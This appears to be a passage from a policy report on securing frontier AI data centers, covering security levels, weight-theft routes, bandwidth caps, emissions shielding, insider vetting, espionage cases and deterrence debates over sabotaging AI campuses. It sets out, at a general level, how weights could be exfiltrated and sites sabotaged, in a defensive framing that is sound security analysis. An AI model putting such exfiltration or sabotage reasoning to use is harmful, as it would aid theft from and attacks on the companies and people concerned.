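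In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It did so in a section on computing for the military and intelligence agencies, so it promised less for commercial campuses. NIST's draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, followed a year later. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the buildings, the control of power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to separate work. NIST took comments until September 25, 2026, and the guidance is voluntary for private companies.

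More standards are being developed. For a workshop in July, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a security framework for AI data centers from its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But by early December there was no finished federal standard that an agency could copy into a lease.

IAPS had asked for such a standard, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against attacks by states. It also wants the government to fund research on neglected defenses, share intelligence about attacks and near misses with AI companies, and move the supply of key components out of China. On intelligence sharing, it notes that OpenAI chose not to report a significant 2023 breach to the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. OpenAI may have been right, but a company has fewer ways to check this than an intelligence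 agency does.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies cannot reach SL5 without a larger government role, because they need isolated facilities at secure locations and help from counterintelligence agencies. The argument is stronger for counterintelligence, since a company can buy remote land and disconnect a network itself but cannot do the work of those agencies.

### The level reached in 2026

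The leading laboratories are well short of SL5. In early December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below SL3.

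These ratings come from unnamed sources, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly places the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, the companies can probably stop a criminal gang but not a capable state. Whether they reach SL3 or fall just below it also matters, because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders.

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. Getting into an employee's account is only one step toward the weights, and a company at SL3 should have a second layer of defense behind it. But a state could use far more resources than a startup has.

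Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures meant to prevent theft of the model weights. The "level 3" refers to Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's later policy names SL4 in its security recommendations for the industry. The Financial Times reports that Anthropic has not reached SL4 itself.

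### Isolated networks and narrow exits

The surest way to keep remote attackers out of a network is to give it no external connections. Thiergart and colleagues propose developing and training models on such a network and keeping the weights in "enclaves" inside it. Only code that has passed tests and carries a cryptographic signature could run in an enclave.

Disconnecting a data center from the internet doesn't stop every cyberattack. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, whose control network had no internet connection. It probably arrived on a USB drive. An isolated data center still has to take in training data, software updates and spare parts, and any of these could carry an attack.

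Sites that train a model together need links between them, which attackers can target. The draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row at each end, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The draft leaves open whether even this would keep out a state, so it bars enclaves from connecting directly over a network and requires transfers too large for the outgoing limit to travel on encrypted drives.

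That limit relies on the weights being large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and can leave only through a link that hardware caps at 1 megabyte per second, sending it out takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

| Maximum outgoing rate | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 12.5 gigabytes per second (a fast data center link) | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
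| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years |

A thief who used the whole 1-megabyte link would need about 23 days to copy the weights, and one who hid them in a tenth of its traffic would need about 230. Compressing the model first, so that each number takes a quarter of the space, would cut the 23 days to about six, with some loss of quality. Sending the uncompressed weights through ten exits with the same cap would cut the 23 days to just over two. The cap also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a memory card, so guards have to search people and control portable storage.

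At one megabyte per second, a connection can carry about 250,000 tokens a second, since each token, the word fragment that models read and write, takes about four bytes. That would support 5,000 research agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would need about 46 megabytes per second, and at that rate a thief could copy the whole model in 12 hours.

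RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some said they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate work. Judging by these figures, both sides could be right about different sites, since the limit suits a campus that serves its own researchers much better than one that answers queries from the public.

### Encrypted computation and trustworthy hardware

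Companies routinely encrypt stored data and data in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt a model's weights to compute with them. **Confidential computing** keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. The chip must prove that it is genuine and running approved software before it receives the decryption key. An intruder who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted data.

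RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing as the next step, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI models. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and chipmakers generally don't promise that their hardware will resist physical tampering. Until they do, data centers must rely on guards and locked halls for that protection.

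Attackers may also tamper with hardware before it arrives. IAPS considers components made in China especially risky but warns that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Guo and Tomlinson are particularly worried about firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a component. Malicious firmware runs below the operating system, so it can survive completely reinstalling that system and even replacing a disk.

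Buyers can require signed firmware, check it each time a machine starts, and inspect samples with X-rays and electrical tests. Sampling works better against widespread tampering than against a few altered parts. If 100 of a campus's 400,000 chips were altered and inspectors examined 1,000 at random, the sample would have about a 22% chance of including an altered chip. A campus on federal land would buy its chips from the same factories as any other, so the location does not reduce this risk.

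### Shielding against electronic emissions

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and draws power in patterns that depend on what it is computing, so eavesdroppers can measure these signals to learn about the computation. The US government calls protection against such eavesdropping TEMPEST. IAPS warns that attackers could use emissions to work out encryption keys, and thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, so a cap on outgoing data would not delay its theft, but the thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

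The power of a radio signal in the open falls with the square of the distance, so moving the nearest public road from 50 meters away to 500 weakens the signal there a hundredfold. Thiergart and colleagues want metal enclosures around the racks that hold the weights, built to a government specification usually described as requiring a ten-billionfold reduction. Shielding therefore weakens the signal far more than any realistic fence line, but a badly sealed door or cable opening can make it ineffective.

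Signals can also travel out along power lines, which need separate filters. A gigawatt campus has many openings for cables, pipes and air, so shielding the racks should be easier than sealing whole buildings. Either is easier to design in than to add later. Few commercial operators now do either. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that current standards rarely recommend enough emissions control outside classified facilities.

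### Where a federal site helps

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model. Seven require physical access, and one of those concerns devices kept away from the site. A good site can also make eavesdropping on cables and emissions harder. Location has little effect on the other 30 or so methods, which include stolen passwords, software flaws and tampered supplies. The count doesn't measure how likely each method is, but remote methods cost less to try and carry less risk of arrest.

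The most direct benefit is standoff distance, which makes it harder to park a van with receivers nearby. This benefit would be small at a site close to homes, like the one at Fort Bliss. A small drone could also carry a receiver over the fence, so distance helps most where the base can stop drones.

Classified threat information could help a tenant recognize a state's methods before an attack, but a lease doesn't provide access to it. The company normally needs cleared staff and a government contract or sponsor, and with both it can receive the same warnings at a private site. Some equipment is also available through government contracts rather than a lease. Thiergart and colleagues note that government contractors can get encryption devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified to a higher standard than the commercial ones in their draft.

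Bases and national laboratories also have rooms already approved for classified work. A tenant with the right contract might use them for meetings or a small operations team. A new data center would need separate approval, which the government normally gives only for its own classified work. For a purely commercial campus, the draft puts the company's security chief in charge of accreditation, which is quicker but less independent.

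A federal campus may also be only one end of the network. If researchers connect to it from an office in San Francisco, that office needs the same protected rooms but won't have Army guards.

### Serving customers and doing fast research

Isolation is hard to reconcile with an AI company's business. Customers expect answers over the internet within seconds. Researchers want to change code and see the result the same day, but under the SL5 draft they could not program interactively in a weight enclave. Models that learn by using live websites would have to train on recorded or simulated ones instead. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity, which is a reason to doubt that companies will adopt them voluntarily.

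Supporters reply that a company can separate training from serving by training its newest model on an isolated campus and sending a copy to ordinary data centers only when the company is ready to release it. Research could be divided similarly. In the draft, AI models design experiments inside the enclave, and the experiments run on less protected machines outside.

The separation works well for a model that has not been released and for one the company keeps for its own use. Thiergart and colleagues expect such internal models to become the most valuable as AI takes over more AI research. But once the company serves a model to the public, a thief can target the copies at the connected sites instead of the isolated campus. RAND recommended developing hardware that would answer queries without releasing the weights, which would reduce this risk.

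Public access to a model also lets others copy its abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way through millions of requests. Fences and isolated training sites don't stop distillation, because the weights never leave the building. The defense is to detect and block the accounts that send the requests.

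Isolating a model's weights does not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the techniques that make models better. A rival with enough chips could then use those techniques to train its own model.

How practical it is to isolate a data center on leased land will depend on its customers. A campus that one company uses only for training could operate without a public connection, but a developer that rents space to many firms would have trouble disconnecting them all. At Fort Bliss, the Army's own section would be much easier to isolate than the commercial part that Carlyle plans to run.

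## Insiders, contractors and construction workers

Even an isolated campus has to let some people in. Air defenses can't stop a technician with a valid badge from walking past the guards and shutting a cooling valve. Many network controls also fail against insiders, because an administrator who enforces a limit on outgoing data can often raise it. Insiders may also know which cameras are broken and when the night shift is short of staff.

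They act for different reasons, and some mean no harm at all:

| Insider | Usual reason | Possible act at a data center | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited spy | Money, or loyalty to another state | Copies weights slowly, plants a device | Counterintelligence, narrow access |
| Thief | A new job or company | Copies designs before resigning | Logs that somebody reads |
| Saboteur | Anger, a cause or orders | Starts a fire, corrupts a training run | Supervision, two-person rules |
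| Coerced employee | Blackmail, threats to relatives | Whatever the blackmailer demands | A safe way to report threats |
| Careless employee | Hurry or habit | Lends a badge, plugs in an infected drive | Training, systems that tolerate mistakes |

A saboteur's motive can be trivial. In May 2012 Casey James Fury, a civilian painter at a Navy shipyard in Maine, set fire to the nuclear submarine USS Miami because he wanted to go home early. The Navy scrapped the submarine rather than pay hundreds of millions of dollars to repair it, and a judge sentenced Fury to 17 years in prison. The shipyard's military fence did not stop him because he worked inside it, and a check for foreign ties would have found nothing.

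### Who has access over a site's life

**Construction crews** are the largest group. The Department of Energy expects about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah and 600 permanent ones. More than 8,000 people may work on the site over time, because electricians, pipefitters and concrete crews come and go.

Construction workers usually have no model to steal, so the danger is what they leave in the building. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure of its new Moscow embassy, some inside concrete cast off-site. It eventually rebuilt the top floors with American workers. The owner of a data center can inspect parts on arrival and photograph every wall and cable duct before crews close it. Inspecting the building once the servers are running would be far more expensive.

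**Equipment installers** handle the servers, switches and chillers, and often work for a supplier the tenant barely knows. They need access for only a few days, but a component they swap could stay in place for years.

**Operators** run the power and cooling, so they can cause an outage at the worst moment, though most have no reason to log in to the computers that hold the model weights.

**The tenant's researchers** may never visit the campus, but they work with the code and the models every day. They also know the ideas behind them, and limits on outgoing data don't apply to what they remember.

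**Remote administrators** may have the widest access of all. They can change permissions, copy disks and delete logs, sometimes from another country.

### Counting the people

If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of turning malicious in a year, the chance of at least one malicious insider is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The middle column uses a *p* of one in 10,000.

| People with access | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
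|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The rates are invented. Nobody knows the true rate, because successful spies don't appear in the statistics and companies often keep thefts quiet. It must also vary from site to site, since a foreign intelligence service will try harder at a leading AI laboratory than at a warehouse.

Cutting access is still worthwhile, because at any of these rates, one-tenth as many people means one-tenth as many expected insiders. The risk also builds up over time. At one in 10,000, a site with 500 people has about a 39% chance of at least one malicious insider over ten years, the same as a site with 5,000 people in a single year.

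The formula probably exaggerates the benefit, because a spy agency doesn't choose people at random. If only 500 have useful access, it will concentrate on them. But a company can vet and supervise 500 people much more closely than 5,000. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of secret files from the National Security Agency in 2013, its director said he planned to cut the number of system administrators by about 90%.

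### Vetting people

An ordinary **background check** confirms a person's identity and looks for a criminal record, often within days. It can also cover past jobs and debts. It screens out some obvious risks but passes anyone who has not yet done anything wrong.

Commercial nuclear plants go further without requiring clearances. Anyone entering their protected areas unescorted, including temporary refueling workers, needs an FBI criminal history check and a psychological assessment. This would be a reasonable model for the later stages of data center construction, but data center owners would generally need a law like the one that gives nuclear plants access to the FBI's records.

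A **security clearance** involves a deeper investigation of a person's finances, foreign contacts and conduct, with interviews for the higher levels. A company can't buy clearances for its staff, because a government agency has to need those people for classified work. In 2024 and early 2025, a new top secret clearance took roughly eight months. The U.S. Department of Energy expected construction at Oak Ridge to take one to two years, so clearing the whole crew before work began would have been impractical.

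Investigators can also do the work badly. The Justice Department accused USIS, once the government's largest background-check contractor, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012 without a proper quality review. In 2015 USIS's parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million in payments.

**Continuous evaluation**, which the government now calls continuous vetting, automatically searches criminal, financial and other records. It can flag an arrest within days, whereas under the old system investigators might not have checked again for five or ten years. Because it relies on records, it can't detect a secret payment that isn't in any database.

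False alarms are a problem because malicious insiders are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is malicious, and a screening system catches 80% of such people but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among 10,000 people, it would flag about 200 innocent ones and have an 80% chance of flagging the malicious one. Somebody would then have to investigate everyone it flagged. David Cattler, a former head of the agency that vets people for clearances, similarly says in C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) that automated tools help human analysts judge context and intent but don't replace them.

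The Energy Department's **human reliability program** covers people in the most sensitive nuclear jobs, such as those who handle nuclear explosives. Each year they go through a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment and a security review, and they face random drug and alcohol tests. These checks can catch a drinking problem or a mental breakdown that a records search would miss. A manager can take someone off sensitive work immediately.

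The program is less likely to catch a calm, sober spy. Its tests also detect only what they screen for. In 2016 the Air Force uncovered LSD use among airmen at a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, where a similar military program covered many of the staff. The military's routine drug test did not include LSD.

### Watching the work

A **two-person rule** requires two qualified people to be present for a sensitive task, such as copying weights or changing the limit on outgoing data. It doesn't require predicting who will become a threat, and it can stop honest mistakes as well as crimes. It takes more staff and can slow emergency repairs at night.

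A two-person rule works only if the second person understands what the first is doing. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had let engineers in China help maintain Defense Department cloud systems under the supervision of American "digital escorts." The escorts had clearances, but many lacked the technical skill to recognize a malicious command. Microsoft then stopped using China-based engineers for that work. The rule can also fail if the two people conspire or trust each other too much.

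**Narrow access** means giving people permission to use only the files and rooms they need, and removing it when the task ends. It limits the damage any type of insider can do, including a careless one, and works from the first day. But permissions tend to accumulate as people change jobs, and researchers dislike having to request each one.

**Logging** records who opened a door or copied a file. It may deter a thief and helps investigators afterward, but it cannot stop anyone unless a person or an automatic alarm reacts in time. Administrators should not be able to edit the logs of their own actions.

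### Jack Teixeira and Linwei Ding

Jack Teixeira was an information technology specialist with a top secret clearance at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord, apparently to impress his friends there.

Supervisors had caught Teixeira taking notes on intelligence reports in September 2022 and told him to stop, but he kept his access. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some colleagues had known about his behavior and not fully reported it. Night crews worked with little supervision, and nobody monitored what they printed. Teixeira pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years. He had passed the vetting and worked in a secure room on a military base, so his case shows that those two protections are not always enough.

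Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centers. According to trial evidence summarized in Particle News' *San Francisco jury convicts ex-Google engineer of AI trade secret theft*, he pasted material into a notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which got around Google's controls against data theft. While he was in China, a colleague used his badge so that he appeared to be at work in the United States.

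Google had records of the uploads but did not find them until December 2023, when it searched his past network activity. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," but it still went undetected for a year and a half.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*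 (2026). He is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Apple reacted faster when Xiaolang Zhang resigned from its self-driving car project in 2018 to join a Chinese company. It checked its logs and camera footage, and the FBI arrested him at an airport about two months later. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and was sentenced to 120 days in prison. Sentences this short may not deter someone who expects to build a company on the stolen material.

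### What the leases require

At Oak Ridge, the clause on the tenant's security plan did not mention background checks or clearances for individual workers. The solicitation did provide for a review of foreign influence throughout the lease, after which the U.S. Department of Energy could bar a person or company from the project with no right of appeal. One possible lease clause would also have required the tenant to give notice before an entity from a "foreign country of concern" got physical or remote access to the equipment. These terms might have helped detect a threat from a foreign maintenance firm, but not one from an American electrician with a grievance.

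The Department of the Air Force would prefer to move the base fence. If it can, the tenant will decide how to vet construction workers and operators. Otherwise, both groups will have to meet the base's entry requirements, which normally include a check of criminal and terrorism records. At Savannah River, workers will need site badges but not clearances.

No signed lease is public, so it is unclear whether any commercial tenant will have to adopt continuous evaluation, a human reliability program or two-person rules. The Energy Department's human reliability program is a poor fit because it covers nuclear duties and requires a security clearance. A lease could still require similar methods for the few dozen people who can move the model weights or override the cooling controls.

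Companies may get help with vetting wherever they build. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum lists vetting among the ways national security agencies can assist willing AI companies.

### The dispute over foreign-born staff

Clearances normally require US citizenship. Naturalized citizens can get them, though relatives abroad may slow the process or lead to a refusal. Requiring clearances for everyone who works on advanced models would therefore exclude many foreign-born researchers, including permanent residents.

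Supporters of exclusion argue that vetting can't remove a foreign government's power over its citizens. In a letter reported by The Washington Times (2026), senators wrote that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had been approved for access to US national laboratories in recent years. They warned that screeners could not reliably identify Communist Party members, and that Beijing could compel even scientists with no government ties to hand over what they had learned. A 2017 Chinese law does require citizens to support intelligence work. According to MeriTalk, lawmakers have considered a wider ban on nationals of adversary countries at the Energy Department's 17 laboratories.

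Former officials have also told Congress that American counterintelligence is not keeping up with Chinese efforts to steal AI technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). It seems safer to admit fewer people if the government can't monitor those it admits.

Opponents reply that the United States would lose much of its AI workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure includes Americans who studied abroad, so it overstates how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. But China is recruiting such researchers, and an American ban could lead some of them to take their knowledge there.

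Suspicion based on origin has also led to weak prosecutions. C4ISRNET reports that prosecutors under the first Trump administration's China Initiative charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud, then dropped nearly all the charges. A citizenship rule would not have stopped Teixeira, Snowden or Fury, who were all Americans.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried something close to exclusion by requiring a license before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access to the models worldwide and kept its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the order after 18 days.

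Just Security proposes vetting employees according to their level of access. Most would get a basic check, people who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would get a closer look at their foreign contacts, and the few who can move raw weights would face an investigation similar to one for a security clearance. Defense exporters already use some of these methods. One obstacle is a California law that gives job candidates the right to see certain background reports, which could reveal to a suspected spy what investigators know.

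The graded approach fits the evidence better than a general ban. It puts the strictest checks on a small group, where they exclude the least talent and prevent the most harm. The senators' point about coercion still applies to that group, because a foreign security service can pressure someone with a clean record if it can reach their parents. A company could reasonably let such a person do research without access to the raw weights, but it would have to accept that some of its ideas might leak.

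## How protection changes a rival state's reasons to attack

Guards, walls and vetting make an attack harder, and they can also change whether a foreign government wants to attack. A well-protected campus is a less attractive target, but a rival that expects the campus to become too well protected to attack may decide to strike before that happens.

### The case for treating AI clusters like weapons sites

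The best-known version of this case is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, by about 2030. He compares a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the technological advantage of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, where the coalition lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 Iraqis. He therefore wants AI data centers to be as physically secure as the most secure military bases, with fortifications, an on-site response team and staff with security clearances. He would protect the sites that run finished models as heavily as those that train them, because both hold the models' weights.

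*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, adds evidence about how exposed the sites are. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces soldiers. One soldier estimated that destroying a key component would cost less than $20,000. The site's security chief thought repairs would take six months to a year, during which a $2 billion facility would stand idle. The report does not describe how the attack would work, so outsiders can't check the estimate, but the estimate fits what is known about outdoor cooling and power equipment.

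The case for weapons-grade protection rests on three premises:

- Advanced AI will give a decisive military advantage to whoever gets it first.
- Rival governments believe this and will act on it.
- A few sites hold the computing power and models that matter.

Aschenbrenner's boldest claim is that superintelligence could let a state defeat even a nuclear-armed rival by finding its submarines and shooting down its missiles. That would take huge numbers of sensors and interceptors, which he assumes robot factories could build quickly.

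It is hard to know what rivals believe. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders were probably not yet convinced. Harris and Harris point out that China announced a trillion yuan of AI investment within days of OpenAI's Stargate announcement, but a government can spend heavily on a technology without planning to attack another country over it.

Computing power is concentrated, though less than these arguments imply. The Modern War Institute article describes a hypothetical economy that depends on a few dozen very large campuses. Destroying one could delay the next model but would not remove a released model, because copies of its weights are on servers elsewhere.

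The US government has adopted some of the language. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program for AI, and the Energy Department has repeatedly made the same comparison (Berg and Ho, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, 2025). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated data center construction as a national security imperative (American Security Project, *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure*, 2026). But the land programs mostly offer sites to commercial tenants and set no weapons-grade standard for protecting them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) similarly finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics.

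### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also expect AI to be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they conclude that no state could safely try to dominate AI alone, because rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They think MAIM already describes the situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

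*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating steps from cyberattacks and poisoned models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. Nobody has to take these steps if the threat alone persuades governments to hold back.

Critics doubt that the threat of attack would provide stable deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments can't reliably tell how far a rival's AI development has progressed. Analysts can count a data center's chillers in satellite images, but they can't tell from those images what the chips inside are training.

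Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds no obvious threshold for doing so. Progress inside the laboratories has been gradual. Insiders told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code, and they expected three-quarters by the end of that year. It is hard to say which level would justify starting a war. The paper also warns that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block the attack, so the threat of attack might give states a reason to develop it faster.

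*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* uses game theory to reach a similar conclusion. Unlike a nuclear war, which both sides lose, a race to superintelligence might have a winner. If the prize is nearly unlimited, racing beats cooperating whatever the other side does, but a smaller prize could make cooperation worthwhile.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to the complaint that MAIM would create a new danger of war. It argues that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Capable states would threaten sabotage anyway, so the sensible course is to add measures that make the threats more stable. This is a good answer to the complaint but a weaker one to the threshold problem, because a state that is certain to make threats can still misjudge when to carry them out.

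### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment works by threatening retaliation, which requires knowing who the attacker was.

A simple model shows how the two work together. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p and brings a gain G. The victim identifies the attacker with probability a and then inflicts harm R. If C is the cost of the attack itself, attacking pays when:

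pG > C + aR

The table uses invented numbers, sets R at 200 and ignores C, which is small by comparison.

| Attack | p | a | G | Expected gain | Expected punishment | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage of an exposed site | 80% | 20% | 100 | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| The same after cheap hardening | 30% | 20% | 100 | 30 | 40 | No |
| The same with better investigation instead | 80% | 50% | 100 | 80 | 100 | No |
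| Missile strike | 80% | 100% | 100 | 80 | 200 | No |
| Missile strike by a state that fears permanent defeat | 80% | 100% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | Yes |

Cheap hardening can deter an attack even if it would not always stop one. It can also push an attacker from using a smuggled drone to using a missile, which can be traced to whoever fired it. Harris and Harris, who consider perfect security impossible, similarly recommend enough protection that any successful attack on a key site can be traced to its source, so that the threat of retaliation is credible.

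The last row is a problem for anyone who thinks AI will be decisive, because the more a rival stands to lose by falling behind, the less the threat of punishment deters it. In this example, only a defense that cut the missile strike's chance of success below 20% would deter it, and American campuses are unlikely to have such a defense soon.

### Whether hardening could provoke an attack

Under MAIM, the vulnerability of data centers restrains every country, so a country that made its own sites invulnerable could race ahead in AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* draws a parallel with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses because such defenses might undermine nuclear deterrence. The treaty let each side defend two sites, later reduced to one. The United States withdrew in 2002.

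A rival might also strike before the protection is ready. Aschenbrenner expects states to have strong incentives to disable an enemy's clusters before the enemy gains an irreversible lead, for example by using superintelligence to develop an impenetrable missile defense. Israel faced a similar choice in June 1981, when it destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. It attacked before the reactor started up, partly because bombing an operating reactor could have spread radioactive material. Iraq responded by putting more effort into a secret weapons program.

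Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is an imperfect precedent, because Iraq could do little to retaliate, while the United States has nuclear weapons. But an underground AI campus would give rivals years of warning before it was finished, because digging is slow and visible to satellites. Even an ordinary project on federal land has a public announcement and a completion date.

Modest hardening carries much less of this risk and is the easiest protection to justify under either theory. A wall around a transformer takes months to build and leaves a major power's missiles as effective as before, so it hardly affects the balance that MAIM describes. It does help against terrorists, small states and saboteurs. One of the soldiers advising Harris and Harris said that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the $20,000 attack.

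Secrecy can give a rival more reason to attack. A rival that can copy an American model may be able to keep up without destroying anything, so strong computer security that prevents copying makes sabotage more tempting. Isolated networks also hide what a campus is doing, and a nervous government may assume the worst. Inspections could reassure it, but they would bring foreign experts into the guarded halls.

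A rival that steals an AI model's weights may still attack the laboratory that built it, so the chance that theft would make an attack less likely doesn't justify leaving the weights exposed. Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which China copies the technology and then quietly sabotages the American laboratory.

### Why the American mainland differs from the Gulf

The United States was already bombing Iran when Iran hit the Amazon sites in March 2026, so the threat of American retaliation was much less of a deterrent. Ukraine and Russia were also already at war when they struck each other's data centers. A state at peace with the United States, by contrast, would be starting a war with a nuclear power if it attacked an American data center.

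A long-range missile fired at Indiana could also be mistaken for a nuclear attack, which isn't a risk when a drone hits a building in Bahrain. American satellites can detect the missile's launch but can't tell what kind of warhead it carries, and the president might have less than half an hour to decide whether it was nuclear.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects more attacks on data centers, including outside the Middle East (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). He is probably right about other war zones. The US mainland would also be in more danger during a war over Taiwan, especially if American forces had already struck targets in China.

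In peacetime, sabotage that a government can deny is more likely than a missile, partly because the owner may mistake it for an ordinary breakdown. The attacker can also hire local criminals. In March 2024, men working for Russia's Wagner Group burned a London warehouse that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The police caught them, and a judge sentenced the organizer, Dylan Earl, to 17 years in prison. Britain expelled Russia's defense attaché over this and other hostile activity, which was a minor penalty for Russia.

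Repairs after sabotage could also be slow if the attacker makes the spare parts. Harris and Harris expect China to delay deliveries of generators and transformers during a race and blame the delays on ordinary shortages.

Secret sabotage can slow a rival, but it is a poor way to deter one. A government that thinks its power transformer failed on its own learns nothing about the risk of racing ahead. For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work, states would have to let each other know what they could sabotage, which would help each side fix its weaknesses.

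### Iran's target list

After the strikes in the Gulf, Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. According to the Modern War Institute, they included Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Oracle. Iran threatened far more property than it could reach, so the list worked partly as a warning to the companies and the governments that host them.

Iran had used similar reasoning during its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. The Revolutionary Guards called Microsoft "not merely a civilian entity" because of its work with the Israeli military, as Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* recounts. According to the same article, an Iranian missile hit a Microsoft data center in Be'er Sheva, but news reports at the time described damage near the company's offices.

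The argument has some basis in fact. Kahn reports that the Pentagon runs military networks on the same commercial clouds as banks and ride-hailing apps. News organizations have also reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. It is not publicly known whether the Bahrain site did any of this work.

### When a data center becomes a lawful target

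In peacetime, the United Nations Charter bans the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. A rival's lead in AI is not an armed attack, so on the usual reading a preventive strike to end that lead would be illegal. A state that feared for its survival might strike anyway.

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict applies equally to both sides, whoever started it. Its standard test comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a lawful target only if two things are true:

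1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

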